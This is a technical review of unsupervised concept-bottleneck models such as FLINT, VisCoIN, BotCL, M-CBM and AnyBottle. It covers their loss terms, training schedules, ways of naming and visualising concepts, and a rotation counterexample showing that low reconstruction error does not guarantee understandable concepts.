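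Parekh and colleagues introduced the entropy of the average partly to stop concepts from turning into class labels, but it can't do this reliably. If the four images in the last row of the table show four different species, each concept is a perfect species detector, and both entropy terms have their best possible values for that activation strength. Adding spare concepts hardly changes this. With 24 concepts and ten equally common classes, ten class detectors with activation 5 and 14 inactive concepts would still give an average entropy of 3.15 nats, close to the maximum of 3.18. Minimising the entropy per image even favours class detectors, because describing a crow by two equally strong concepts, as in (5, 5, 0, 0), raises that entropy from 0.12 to 0.73. Parekh and colleagues found that the entropy terms could push concepts towards single classes in a deep ResNet, and kept the terms' weight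 low there.

### Orthogonal filters

None of these terms directly compares one concept with another. In VisCoIN, Parekh and colleagues added a kernel orthogonality loss to reduce redundancy. The last convolutional layer of the concept encoder has a filter for each concept, a list of weights that determines which hidden features the concept responds to. If the filters are the rows of a matrix K, a common form of the penalty is

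L_orth = ‖KKᵀ − I‖²

Each entry of KKᵀ is the dot product of two filters, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The filters (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a dot product of 0.8, which gives a penalty of 2 × 0.8² = 1.28. The filters (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a dot product of 0, so they have no penalty.

Orthogonal filters can still produce identical concept values. If two features always occur together in the training images, such as a crow's black wings and black tail, a concept for each will be active on the same photographs. A penalty on correlations between the concept values would detect this, but it would also penalize concepts for properties that really do occur together.

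In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) draw on such decorrelation methods for text classifiers that learn concepts at several layers. They combine a redundancy penalty with terms for selective activation and for coherence between neighbouring pieces of text. On some tasks they also control how often the network uses each concept. They treat low redundancy as a practical goal and do not claim that the concepts are statistically independent.

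### LCBM's prior on how often a concept is on

LCBM's concepts are either on or off, so its designers could specify how often each should be on. They set this target probability, α, to 0.2 and penalised the KL divergence from it. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* explains that the penalty must apply to a batch of images because, applied to single images, it would push every concept's probability towards 0.2 on every image, even when the network should be nearly certain whether, for example, a striped wing is present. LCBM therefore averages each concept's probability over the batch and compares only the average with 0.2.

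The following values are for one concept and a batch of five photographs.

| Probability that the concept is on | Penalty applied per image, averaged | Penalty applied to the batch average |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.2 on all five | 0 | 0 |
| 0 on all five | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1 on all five | 1.61 | 1.61 |

The batch version allows confident answers but doesn't require them, since a probability of 0.2 on every photograph also incurs no penalty. The other losses encourage confident answers, because a concept that switches on at random gives the classifier and the decoder no information.

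The prior also determines how long explanations are. If every concept is on for 20% of the images, an average image has 3 active concepts out of 15 on CIFAR-10, but about 22 out of 112 on the bird dataset. A concept that is on for only 1% of the images has a penalty of 0.18, nearly as high as one that is never on. Two identical concepts satisfy the prior as well as two different ones.

### Predicting rotations

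Other training signals can supplement or replace the decoder. Sarkar and colleagues supplement it with a rotation-prediction task. This raised accuracy from the concepts by only 0.07 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.32 on birds, while the main network's accuracy fell by between 0.25 and 1.15 points on all four datasets. The task may also make the concepts less useful, because their values must encode the image's orientation, which is irrelevant to whether a bird has a striped wing.

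### BotCL and the contrastive loss

In *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the decoder in one version of their Bottleneck Concept Learner (BotCL). They argue that reconstruction suits images in which each visual element has a fixed place, such as the sharp angle at the top right of a handwritten 7, but that natural photographs vary too much to be rebuilt from a short list of concepts.

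BotCL gives each concept a learned reference vector and compares it with every position in the image's hidden representation. The matches add up to a concept value t between 0 and 1, and a single layer with fixed weights predicts the class from these values. A contrastive loss compares pairs of images. It rescales each image's concept values to run from −1 to 1, takes the dot product s of the two lists, and turns s into a probability σ(s). The loss is −log σ(s) for two images of the same class and −log(1 − σ(s)) for images of different classes.

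With four concepts, if two crows both have the values (1, 1, −1, −1), the products of their values sum to 4 and the loss is 0.02. A raven with the values (1, 1, −1, 1) differs from the crows in one concept, so the sum for a crow and the raven is 2. Because they belong to different species, the loss for this pair is 2.13. The contrastive loss thus discourages assigning the same concept values to similar species, even when they share the property. It needs class labels but no concept labels, and concept values that only encode the class can satisfy it.

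BotCL adds three more penalties, which encourage the image regions where a concept is found to resemble each other, the regions of different concepts to differ, and the concept values to be close to 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues found that the first two had little effect on accuracy for photographs but made training fail when their weights were large. Pushing the values too strongly towards 0 and 1 lowered accuracy, because they had also recorded details such as how much of the image a concept covered.

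The contrastive loss made a much larger difference. The ImageNet results in this table are for the first 200 classes. The synthetic images contain simple shapes, five of which determine the classes.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | BotCL, reconstruction | BotCL, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 73.1% | 69.3% | 74.0% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 78.6% | 72.0% | 79.5% |
| Digits | 98.8% | 98.3% | 98.0% |
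| Synthetic shapes | 99.9% | 78.5% | 99.8% |

The contrastive loss also did better in the LCBM experiments, which used a ResNet-18 for both versions, but the accuracies were much lower. On birds, BotCL reached 51.12% with the contrastive loss and 20.11% with reconstruction. The contrastive version was also more accurate on digits, although the experiments used different tasks, such as telling odd digits from even ones. The size of the advantage evidently depends on the setup, and accuracy alone doesn't show whether the contrastive concepts are easier to understand.

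A contrastive signal can also make written concepts more varied. *S²COPE* (2026) uses a contrastive reward to train a vision-language model to generate concepts for images. Before this training, the model kept repeating generic descriptions. During training, the number and proportion of distinct concepts rose and then levelled off.

### Keeping concepts the same across domains

A concept for round clock faces should respond to both photographs and drawings. Sinha and colleagues use the term "concept shift" for when similar objects get different concept values in different domains like these. They kept SENN's decoder and added two main signals for cases where one domain has many training images and another has few.

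The first is a contrastive loss that doesn't use class labels. It makes several altered versions of an image, then trains the encoder to give them similar concept values and to give other images different ones. The second, prototype grounding, keeps a list of typical concept values for each class c, a weighted average over both domains:

C_c = μ · (mean over source images) + (1 − μ) · (mean over target images)

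If "round face" averages 0.9 for photographed clocks and 0.5 for drawn ones, the typical value with μ = 0.5 is 0.7, and the loss pulls the values for clocks in both domains towards it. A smaller term makes concept values similar across images of the same class and domain.

Sinha and colleagues measured accuracy in the target domain, which had few training images. On Office-Home, which has 65 kinds of everyday objects in four styles, they tested all 12 combinations of source and target. The basic system averaged 66.1%, compared with 65.6% with grounding and 67.3% with both grounding and the contrastive loss. Grounding alone didn't help on this dataset, but it did on digits, where it raised accuracy on photographed house numbers from 11% to 23% in a system trained mainly on handwritten digits. The researchers did not test the contrastive loss without grounding, so its separate contribution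 is unclear.

Grounding also raised within-class consistency from 0.86 to 0.94 on handwritten digits. But grounding pulls all images of a class towards the same values, which is what this score measures. A high score also doesn't ensure accurate classification. BotCL scored 0.93 on the same digits, yet classified only 17% of them correctly after training mainly on digits from the postal service, and 38% after training mainly on house numbers.

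### An order of training

Parekh and colleagues report that introducing all of FLINT's losses at once often leads to very poor results. They add them in this order:

1. In the first two epochs (passes over the training data), train with the classification and reconstruction losses only, until the network is reasonably accurate.
2. In the third epoch, add the fidelity loss.
3. From the fourth epoch on, add the entropy and ℓ1 terms, and train with everything for the remaining epochs.

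A bottleneck skips the second step, and a frozen classifier needs no classification loss.

Exactly when the fidelity loss and sparsity terms are introduced matters little, as long as enough training remains. On CIFAR-10, Parekh and colleagues trained for 25 epochs, delayed the fidelity loss, and always added the sparsity terms one epoch after it. An explanation here includes every concept with a relevance above 0.2.

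| Fidelity loss starts in epoch | Agreement with the network | Reconstruction loss | Concepts per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93.5% | 0.421 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 93.9% | 0.422 | 1.9 |
| 21 | 91.2% | 0.450 | 3.7 |
| 24 | 86.3% | 0.524 | 4.5 |

The network's own accuracy stayed between 84.2% and 85.0% under every schedule, so it can't be used to detect undertrained concepts.

### How many concepts to use

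There is no standard number of concepts. For 200 bird species, BotCL used 50, LCBM 112, FLINT 180 and VisCoIN 256. Sarkar and colleagues used 312 to match the number of human-labelled attributes. Sinha and colleagues set the number of concepts equal to the number of classes and report that other choices made no significant difference to accuracy. But having as many concepts as classes makes it easy for each concept to stand for one class.

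With too few concepts, each has to cover several unrelated properties. When FLINT had 4 concepts for the ten digits, each was relevant to many classes, and the pictures generated to show what it responded to were muddled. Concepts start to repeat when there are too many. Sarkar and colleagues trained a version with 15 concepts on CIFAR-10 that had two each for horses, trucks and cars, though it also learned a concept for deer, which the versions with 5 and 10 concepts had missed. BotCL's training tended to fail on every dataset with a large number of concepts.

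Parekh and colleagues suggest increasing the number of concepts only until agreement on held-out training data stops rising quickly. This rule can conflict with lowering the reconstruction loss. On digits, it would pick 8 concepts from the numbers they tried, but increasing to 25 cut that loss by almost half.

Even knowing the true number of relevant properties may not be enough to choose the number of concepts. In BotCL's synthetic images, only five shapes determined the classes, but accuracy was 83.5% with 5 concepts and 99.8% with 15. The larger set was also better at giving each shape its own concept.

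Using fewer concepts than classes prevents a model from giving each class its own concept. LCBM's 20 concepts for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 included broad groups such as flowers, large carnivores and aquatic animals. However, a model with fewer concepts than classes can still use them as an arbitrary code for the classes, because seven on-off values are enough to number 100 classes.

### Symptoms and remedies

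| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Each image activates one concept, and each concept belongs to one class | Fidelity or entropy weight too high, hidden layer too close to the output, or as many concepts as classes | Lower those weights, use an earlier layer, raise the reconstruction weight or change the number of concepts |
| Two concepts are active on the same images | Too many concepts, or no penalty on overlap | Use fewer concepts, or add an orthogonality or decorrelation penalty |
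| Some concepts are never active | Sparsity term too strong, or nothing rewards using all the concepts | Lower the ℓ1 weight, or add an average-entropy term or a batch prior |
| Most concepts are active on most images | Sparsity term too weak, or large weights compensate for small values | Add the entropy per image, raise the ℓ1 weight or limit the weights |
| Concept values keep growing | Entropy terms without an ℓ1 term | Add the ℓ1 term |
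| On-off concepts have about the same probability on every image | Prior applied to each image | Apply the prior to the batch average |
| Agreement with the network drops as explanations get shorter | ℓ1 weight too high | Lower it |
| One concept responds to many unrelated things | Too few concepts | Add concepts until agreement and reconstruction level off |
| Training fails early | All losses introduced at once, too many concepts, or penalties too strong | Add the losses one at a time, use fewer concepts or lower the weights |
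| Concept values differ between photographs and drawings of the same thing | No training signal connects the domains | Add a contrastive loss on altered images, and test whether prototype grounding helps |

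## Showing and naming what was learned

Concepts learned without labels have values but no names. For a photograph of a crow, the explanation might list concept 17 with a relevance of 1.00 and concept 42 with a relevance of 0.58. A user can't interpret this until someone finds out what each concept responds to. Researchers usually make pictures for each concept first, then describe the pictures in words.

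The amount of work depends on how many class-concept pairs are relevant. On the QuickDraw sketches, FLINT has 24 pairs with an average relevance above 0.2. On birds, Parekh and colleagues counted about 10 such concepts per species for FLINT and 27 for VisCoIN. Across 200 species, that makes roughly 2,000 pairs to inspect for FLINT and 5,400 for VisCoIN.

### The images that activate a concept most

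The simplest method ranks the training images by the value of one concept and shows the top few. For FLINT, Parekh and colleagues take the three highest-ranked images from each class for which the concept is relevant. This was enough to interpret two concepts for the handwritten digit 1, one responding to vertical strokes and the other to slanted ones.

The top images for a concept often share several properties, so they may not show which one it responds to. One CIFAR-10 concept had its highest values on white dogs, but the photographs did not show whether it responded to the fur, the face or the pose. Images from one class also resemble each other regardless of what the concept responds to.

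Top images also leave out weaker activations. Suppose a concept has an activation of 5 on crows and 2 on every dark car. No car appears among the top images, so a user would name the concept "crow" and misread it whenever it activates on a car.

### Images optimised to activate a concept

To find out which part of an image matters, Parekh and colleagues change the image until the concept responds more strongly. They search for the image x that maximises

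λ_φ φⱼ(x) − λ_tv TV(x) − λ_bo Bo(x)

Here φⱼ(x) is the value of concept j. TV, the total variation, is high when neighbouring pixels differ, so subtracting it discourages noise. Bo keeps the pixel values within a fixed range. The search starts from a copy of one of the top images, with its values reduced to 30% or 40%, and runs for 300 steps, strengthening patterns that raise the concept value.

For the white dogs, the area around the eyes and nose became the most prominent. A concept for high-heeled sandals responded to the thin diagonal line of the heel with empty space around it. On QuickDraw, one concept was relevant to both dogs and lions. The optimised pictures of both showed similar curved strokes, which formed the dogs' ears and mouth and the lions' mane. Someone who looked only at dogs might have called this concept "dog's ear".

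An optimised image shows what can raise a concept's value, which may differ from what usually raises it in real photographs. For large photographs, the method also tends to fill the picture with repeated patterns, which can make the concept hard to recognise. Parekh and colleagues give the example of a bird concept for yellow heads. FLINT's optimised bird pictures were further from real photographs than VisCoIN's generated ones, with an FID of 26.55 compared with 11.71. Each optimised picture in this comparison also took 1,000 backward passes through the network, while VisCoIN needs one forward pass.

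### Images regenerated with a changed concept

A decoder can also show what a concept stands for. In FLINT, Parekh and colleagues set one concept to zero, decode the image again and compare the two reconstructions. Two concepts for cats looked nearly the same in the optimised pictures, but removing each in turn suggested that one represented the left ear and the other the right.

In the same test, removing a concept that mainly responds to blotchy textures unexpectedly changed the reconstruction of heads on the right side of the picture, so the concept's value also carried information about where the head was. Parekh and colleagues warn that concepts can be entangled in this way, and that the comparison is not always informative when they are.

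VisCoIN's generator makes such changes easier to see. Parekh and colleagues multiply one concept value by a factor λ and leave the others unchanged. A factor of 0 removes the concept, 1 gives the ordinary reconstruction, and 4 exaggerates the concept. For one concept relevant to the bronzed cowbird, a factor of 4 enlarged the bird's red eye, and the researchers named the concept "red eye".

The change sometimes affects more than one feature. One concept for faces added both a beard and a squint, and another, with a different generator, controlled both smiling and long hair. Large factors also move the generator's input away from the inputs that produce realistic images. Parekh and colleagues found the pictures reliable up to a factor of 3 or 4.

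Regenerated images can hide part of what a concept responds to. VisCoIN's supporting representation controls the image's coarsest features and stays fixed while the concept changes, so if the encoder responds to a bird's pose, the regenerated images may not show it. More generally, these images show how a concept's value affects the generator's output, which can differ from what in a photograph leads the encoder to produce that value. For example, a concept that becomes active on water might make the generator draw webbed feet, because the two often occur together in the training photographs.

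Parekh and colleagues tested whether each concept changes different images in the same way. For every concept, they took 100 images on which it was highly active and generated two versions of each, one with the concept set to zero and one with it set to twice its maximum. They trained a simple classifier to tell the two versions apart and tested it on new images. On birds, the classifier was right 85.0% of the time for VisCoIN, 72.6% for FLINT and 55.6% for the system of Sarkar and colleagues, compared with 50% for guessing. The test doesn't show whether a concept changes only one feature, since a concept that always adds both a beard and a squint would pass easily.

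A second test compares the changes with human vocabulary. Parekh and colleagues trained a network to recognise the 312 human-labelled bird attributes and applied it to both versions of each image. For each concept, they found the attribute whose probability most often rose by more than 0.1. On average, that attribute's probability rose by this much in 64.4% of the images for VisCoIN and 39.6% for FLINT. Choosing the best of 312 attributes raises the score for any concept, so the difference between the systems is more informative than either number.

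### FLINT's survey

Parekh and colleagues wrote descriptions of 10 of FLINT's 24 QuickDraw concepts and showed them to 20 people, with each concept's top images and their optimised versions. The respondents rated whether the patterns "can be meaningfully associated to the textual description". Four of the descriptions were deliberately wrong and mentioned a part of the animal or object that the optimised images did not emphasise.

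| Descriptions | Answers | Agreed | Disagreed | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 correct | 120 | 77.5% | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| 4 wrong | 80 | 8.8% | 83.7% | 7.5% |

The wrong descriptions make the result more convincing, because people who agreed with any plausible text would have accepted them too. The survey supports the conclusion that people can tell a fitting description of these pictures from a wrong one, which is narrower than Parekh and colleagues' conclusion that people can understand FLINT's concepts. The researchers supplied both the pictures and the text, so respondents did not have to work out a concept's meaning themselves. They also did not have to predict whether the concept would be active on a new sketch, which would test whether the description holds beyond the selected examples.

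The sample was also narrow. Seventeen of the respondents were between 24 and 31, and at least 16 had a master's-level education in a field close to computer science, electrical engineering or statistics. The survey covered simple sketches and included no concepts from other methods for comparison.

### Starting from names

Describing concepts by hand becomes impractical when there are hundreds. Label-free concept bottleneck models, which Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoid this problem by choosing the names first. A language model lists features that distinguish each class, such as "black wings" for a crow. CLIP, an image-text model, then scores how well each phrase matches each training image, and these scores replace human labels. A small layer learns to predict the scores from a classifier's hidden representation, and a final linear layer uses the predicted scores to predict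 the class.

Every concept has a name from the start, but the name may not refer to anything visible. Parekh and colleagues mention "loyal/honest" as a concept for dogs. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model proposed "warm to the touch" and "medical report" as concepts for photographs of skin lesions. CLIP still scores every image for such phrases, and the bottleneck learns to predict those scores.

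Scores for visible properties can also be wrong. Debole and colleagues describe a model that calls red apples "orange", so its explanation misleads users about what it detected. They propose spreading a few human labels to similar images. This relies on the image-text model placing red apples close together even when it mislabels them.

### Building a bottleneck from sparse-autoencoder units

Another approach finds the concepts in a trained network first and names them afterwards. De Santis and colleagues call their version, published in March 2026, a Mechanistic Concept Bottleneck Model (M-CBM). They build it in these steps:

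1. They train a sparse autoencoder on the hidden representation of a frozen image classifier. It has at most four times as many units as the representation has numbers. They remove units that are almost never active, as long as this barely affects the classifier's performance.
2. For each remaining unit, they show GPT-4.1, a language model that accepts images, 10 images that strongly activate the unit and 10 that don't. The relevant regions of the active images are highlighted, and half of the inactive images are chosen to look similar to the active ones. The model proposes a name, which may not be the name of a class. Units with nearly identical names become one concept.
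3. GPT-4.1 then labels the concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images, about half of which activate the unit. It receives them in grids of 25, along with the name and the 25 images that activate the unit most.
4. A new concept layer learns to predict these labels from the classifier's hidden representation. A sparse linear layer predicts the class from the output.

This produced 278 concepts for birds, 73 for skin lesions and 2,648 for ImageNet. Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or around $420 for ImageNet.

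De Santis and colleagues compared methods at the same explanation length, measured as the average number of concepts needed to cover 95% of the total contribution to a class score, ignoring signs. If the contributions for "crow" are 1.80, 1.05 and −0.30, the first two cover 90% of the total, so all three are needed. The table shows accuracy when each method is limited to an average of five concepts. The "object detector" column shows a method that labels its concepts with Grounding DINO, a network that finds objects matching a phrase.

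| Dataset | Ordinary network | Label-free | Object detector | M-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.67% | 58.08% | 69.12% | 73.70% |
| Skin lesions | 79.37% | 61.44% | 64.55% | 72.75% |
| ImageNet | 76.15% | 62.20% | too slow to run | 72.18% |

The advantage shrinks when explanations can use more concepts. Averaged over limits from 5 to 30 concepts, M-CBM scored 74.18% on birds and the label-free method scored 71.09%. M-CBM differs from its competitors both in taking its concepts from the classifier and in getting its labels from GPT-4.1, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

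M-CBM also predicted its own concepts better. De Santis and colleagues report how often a model scores an image labelled as having a concept higher than one labelled as lacking it, where 50% is chance. On birds, M-CBM reached 90.04% and the object-detector method 62.03%. For the worst tenth of concepts, the figures were 79.05% and 45.60%. But the test labels for M-CBM also came from GPT-4.1, so De Santis and colleagues point out that high scores show only that the concepts are consistent and learnable, not that the model learned them as intended.

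### AnyBottle, selecting concepts by disagreement

To avoid naming thousands of units that a task doesn't need, the method in *AnyBottle*, from October 2026, selects the useful ones first. It starts with a frozen image or text network and a sparse autoencoder trained on its activations. A small black-box classifier on the same network serves as the teacher. The method then adds concepts one at a time:

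1. Fit the teacher's outputs as closely as possible using only the concepts selected so far. The part that remains unexplained is the residual, R.
2. Take the inputs with the largest residuals and find the regions that matter to the teacher but not to the current bottleneck.
3. Collect the unused concepts that are most active in those regions.
4. Add the concept with the highest score, sⱼ = ‖cⱼᵀR‖ / ‖cⱼ‖, where cⱼ lists the concept's values on all inputs. Then retrain the bottleneck and repeat.

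The score favours concepts that are active where the bottleneck's prediction is too low. Suppose the residuals for "crow" on four images are 0.6, 0.4, −0.5 and −0.5. A concept with the values (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 1.0 / √2, or about 0.71. A concept active on all four images scores 0, because it doesn't distinguish the first two from the others. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the eleventh round added a concept for toothed chains, which improved recognition of chainsaws, and the fifteenth added one for small spheres, which helped with golf balls.

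After selection, the bottleneck trains with a random number of concepts switched off, always starting from the end of the list. It can then predict from the first few concepts and stop once its confidence is high enough. It needed two concepts to recognise one gorilla with more than 90% confidence, but 14 to reach 95% for a polar bear.

The next table compares the finished bottleneck with its teacher. Accuracy is averaged over classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

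| Images | Classes | Concepts selected | Accuracy compared with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 10 | 34 | +0.3 points |
| Dog breeds | 10 | 37 | −1.8 |
| Machines | 15 | 110 | +0.3 |
| Animals and machines | 20 | 76 | −0.3 |
| Flowers | 102 | 166 | +1.1 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 447 | −2.2 |

The method also works for text. On news articles, a classifier using about 94 concepts reached 90.36% accuracy, compared with 90.42% for one using all 31,477 active units. On sentences from biomedical abstracts, 100 concepts gave higher accuracy (76.03%) than all 25,893 active units (73.58%).

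The selection rule shortened the concept lists but generally had only a modest effect on accuracy. Averaged over the image datasets, the full method used 145 concepts and was 0.4 points less accurate than the teacher, while a version that picked concepts at random used 231 and was 2.1 points less accurate. Skin lesions were an exception, where random selection was 11.7 points less accurate than the teacher.

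The bottleneck also inherits the teacher's faults. If the teacher recognises a disease by a ruler in the photograph, the method will look for a concept that responds to rulers. *AnyBottle* argues that users can spot such shortcuts more easily in a list of a few dozen concepts than in one of thousands. This depends on the concepts being named correctly. The list for skin lesions also still had 447 entries.

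### Why a name is only a hypothesis

A name summarises only a small sample of the images that activate a concept. Ten pictures of crows on branches fit "black plumage", "perching bird" and "dark shape against the sky" equally well. Similar images that don't activate the concept can rule out some of these names, so De Santis and colleagues include them when they ask GPT-4.1 for a name. The names can still be wrong. Several of the concepts M-CBM learned for common moles were named after skin tones. De Santis and colleagues suspect that highlighting the skin around the mole changed how the skin looked, and that GPT-4.1 described the highlighting.

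*AnyBottle* tested the names of its text concepts by using them for prediction. One language model described each concept from the documents that activated it most. A second model, given only this description, predicted how active the concept would be on other documents. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.47 with the real activations for news and 0.53 for biomedical sentences. A correlation of 0.5 means that the description accounts for about a quarter of the variation. With a much weaker teacher, the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.15.

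For images, *AnyBottle* uses an automated agent that tests its guesses by generating or editing pictures, for example by changing an object's colour but keeping its shape. These experiments take too many resources to run on thousands of units but are feasible for a few dozen. Nobody has yet checked the resulting names systematically, and *AnyBottle* recommends that a person review them.

The two methods handle a wrong name differently. *AnyBottle* keeps the original unit's activation as the concept value, so a wrong name misleads the user but doesn't change the prediction. M-CBM retrains its concept layer on labels for the name. This should bring the concept values closer to the name's meaning, but they may no longer match the unit the classifier learned. De Santis and colleagues chose to retrain because a name may not describe a unit's real role, and such descriptions are hard to verify.

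### Accurate predictions from the wrong concepts

A bottleneck can classify images well even if its concept values don't match their names. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, June 2026) examines methods that add named concepts to a frozen network. Some of these methods learn the concepts from a separate collection of labelled images. Others, including the label-free method, use labels from an image-text model. In the paper, concept scores are "faithful" if they match the true concepts in the task's images. This report uses "concept accuracy" for that property because faithfulness was defined differently earlier.

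The concepts were first replaced with random combinations of the numbers in the hidden representation. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose with the number of random combinations and approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. Methods that used real concept lists did only slightly better than those that used the same number of random combinations.

To see why this works, suppose the hidden representation consists of two numbers, a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, and two random "concepts" compute 2a − b = 1.6 and a + 3b = 1.5. Neither concept means anything, but solving the two equations recovers a and b exactly, so the final classifier can use all the original information. Schmalwasser and colleagues proved more generally that if a representation has d numbers but varies along only m independent directions, m random combinations are normally enough to recover it, even when m is much smaller than d.

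De Santis and colleagues saw a similar effect when they replaced M-CBM's concept names with random words before the labelling step. On birds, the real names led to higher accuracy when explanations were limited to three to five concepts. With ten or more, the random words did about as well, which they attribute to leakage.

To measure concept accuracy directly, Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a set of synthetic images in which the shape, colour and texture of every object are known. The task was to sort single objects, such as a red striped square, into 36 classes. They tested each set of concept scores with two final classifiers. One learned to predict the class from the scores, as usual. The other applied the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes, so it could succeed only if each score measured the concept it was named after.

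| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Trained classifier | Fixed correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels, 25% flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier was almost perfect in every case, because it can learn to compensate for wrong scores. If the score for "red" is high for squares, the classifier uses it to recognise squares. With Grounding DINO's labels, the fixed rule did barely better than guessing, which would be right 2.8% of the time. The 85% concept accuracy in that row probably reflects how rarely each concept occurs. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that Grounding DINO often missed concepts that were present. Because each object has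 only one shape, one colour and one texture, a model that marks most concepts as absent is still right most of the time.

Random labelling errors did little harm because they cancel out over many images, but systematic errors don't. If an image-text model labels images of water as containing boats, the concept layer learns the same mistake. According to Schmalwasser and colleagues, labelling errors don't shift the learned concept if the product of the error and each number in the hidden representation averages to zero. They therefore propose measuring the correlation between the error and the representation. Grounding DINO had the lowest correlation of the three labelling models (0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), yet its concepts did worst under the fixed rule, so the correlation alone is a poor guide to which model to use.

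Schmalwasser and colleagues use a more practical check for concepts learned from separate images. They train a classifier to tell those images from the task's images. If it succeeds easily, the concepts are unlikely to transfer. The resulting measure requires no concept labels for the task, and its correlation with the real concept errors on Elements was above 0.9.

Results on Elements probably understate how well image-text models work on photographs, since the models learned from natural images and Elements contains simple shapes on a white background. The study also did not test M-CBM or AnyBottle. But M-CBM learns from GPT-4.1's labels and could pick up GPT-4.1's systematic errors in the same way, and a test against GPT-4.1's own labels would not reveal them. Human labels for a small sample of images, like the 1% that Debole and colleagues used, would make it possible to check for these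 errors.

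## Checking whether low reconstruction error means understandable concepts

Finding out whether people understand a concept takes pictures, names and participants. Reconstruction error takes none of these, because a computer can calculate it for every image. Researchers therefore often treat a low error as a sign that the concepts are understandable. The argument has two premises:

1. If a decoder can rebuild an image from the concept values, the values hold the image's content.
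2. If the values hold the image's content, the concepts mean something to people.

The first premise is fairly safe as long as the decoder doesn't fill in much of the picture itself. When the decoder rebuilds hidden activations, a low error also limits how far the network's outputs can shift. The second premise is weaker, because a set of values can hold an image's content even if no single value stands for something a person would recognise.

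### Who relies on the argument

Sarkar and colleagues added their decoder so that the concepts would capture the semantics of the image, and they argue that it leads to meaningful explanations. Much work on sparse autoencoders makes a similar assumption. According to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), a fundamental premise of the method is that training for both reconstruction and sparsity yields units that match the network's true features and correspond to meaningful concepts.

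Schneider and Vlachos (2022), in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, assume that low reconstruction error makes an explanation understandable, and they define comprehensibility accordingly. Their system, ClaDec, trains a decoder to reconstruct the input image from the activations of one layer of a trained classifier. They measure the comprehensibility of the reconstruction X̂ by its distance from the original, ‖X − X̂‖. They reason that people are more familiar with the things in the training images than with a network's internal representations, so an explanation that resembles those images should be easier to understand.

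This makes sense for ClaDec, whose users look at the rebuilt picture. They can see, for example, that a layer keeps the shape of a handbag but not its exact shade of grey. But the distance doesn't show whether people would understand any single number in the layer. Schneider and Vlachos point out that an unmodified copy of the input would be easy to understand but reveal nothing about the classifier, so they measure fidelity separately, by training a new classifier on the rebuilt pictures. On CIFAR-100, pictures rebuilt from the third-last layer of one network had an error of 0.13, compared with 0.05 for an ordinary autoencoder, but a classifier trained on them was 43% accurate, compared with 37% for one trained on the autoencoder's pictures.

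In a footnote, Schneider and Vlachos mention that a single number can in theory encode any input without loss. For example, an encoder could write each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image as three digits and join them into the decimals of one number, which would have 9,216 digits. A decoder could then rebuild the image perfectly, but nobody could read that number as a concept.

### The best case for it

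Real networks can't use this trick, because they usually store numbers with about seven significant digits. They also have a limited number of concepts and a decoder of limited power. Under these limits, the most compact description of an image may use recurring things that people have also learned to recognise, such as wheels and beaks. Korznikov and colleagues describe a version of this idea for sparse autoencoders, in which any unit that points in the wrong direction should cause a large error because only a few units may be active at once.

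LCBM's results on handwritten digits fit this idea well. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* trained it to tell odd digits from even ones, and its ten concepts corresponded to the ten digits. The labels give no reason to distinguish a 3 from a 7, since both are odd, but a decoder needs that distinction to reconstruct the image.

### A rotation that leaves the losses unchanged

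A simple counterexample shows that reconstruction alone doesn't favour understandable concepts. Suppose a network describes birds by two concepts, "black plumage" and "stout beak", and computes the score for "crow" as 2.0 × plumage + 1.5 × beak. A second network rotates these values by 45 degrees and uses the results as its concepts:

A = (plumage + beak) / √2

B = (beak − plumage) / √2

| Bird | Black plumage | Stout beak | Concept A | Concept B | Score for "crow" |
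|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Cormorant | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 2.0 |
| White cockatoo | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.5 |

The second network's decoder can recover the original values, since plumage = (A − B) / √2 and beak = (A + B) / √2. It then draws exactly the same pictures. The classifier gets the same scores with a weight of 2.47 for A and −0.35 for B. In general, if c is the list of concept values and R is a rotation, the new values are Rc. Multiplying by Rᵀ, the reverse rotation, gives back c, and both the decoder and the classifier can do this in their first layer.

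The two networks therefore have identical classification, reconstruction and fidelity losses but different explanations. The first network's explanation attributes 2.0 of the crow's score to its plumage and 1.5 to its beak. The second's attributes the whole score of 3.5 to concept A, which has the same value for a cormorant and a cockatoo, although the two birds differ in both plumage and beak.

SENN's stability penalty doesn't rule out the rotation either. The penalty depends on the product of the weights and the concepts' responses to each pixel, and rotating both leaves the product unchanged. Requiring concept values to be zero or positive excludes concept B but still allows other mixtures. For example, the two concepts could be "plumage + beak" and "beak", and a decoder could recover plumage by subtracting the second from the first.

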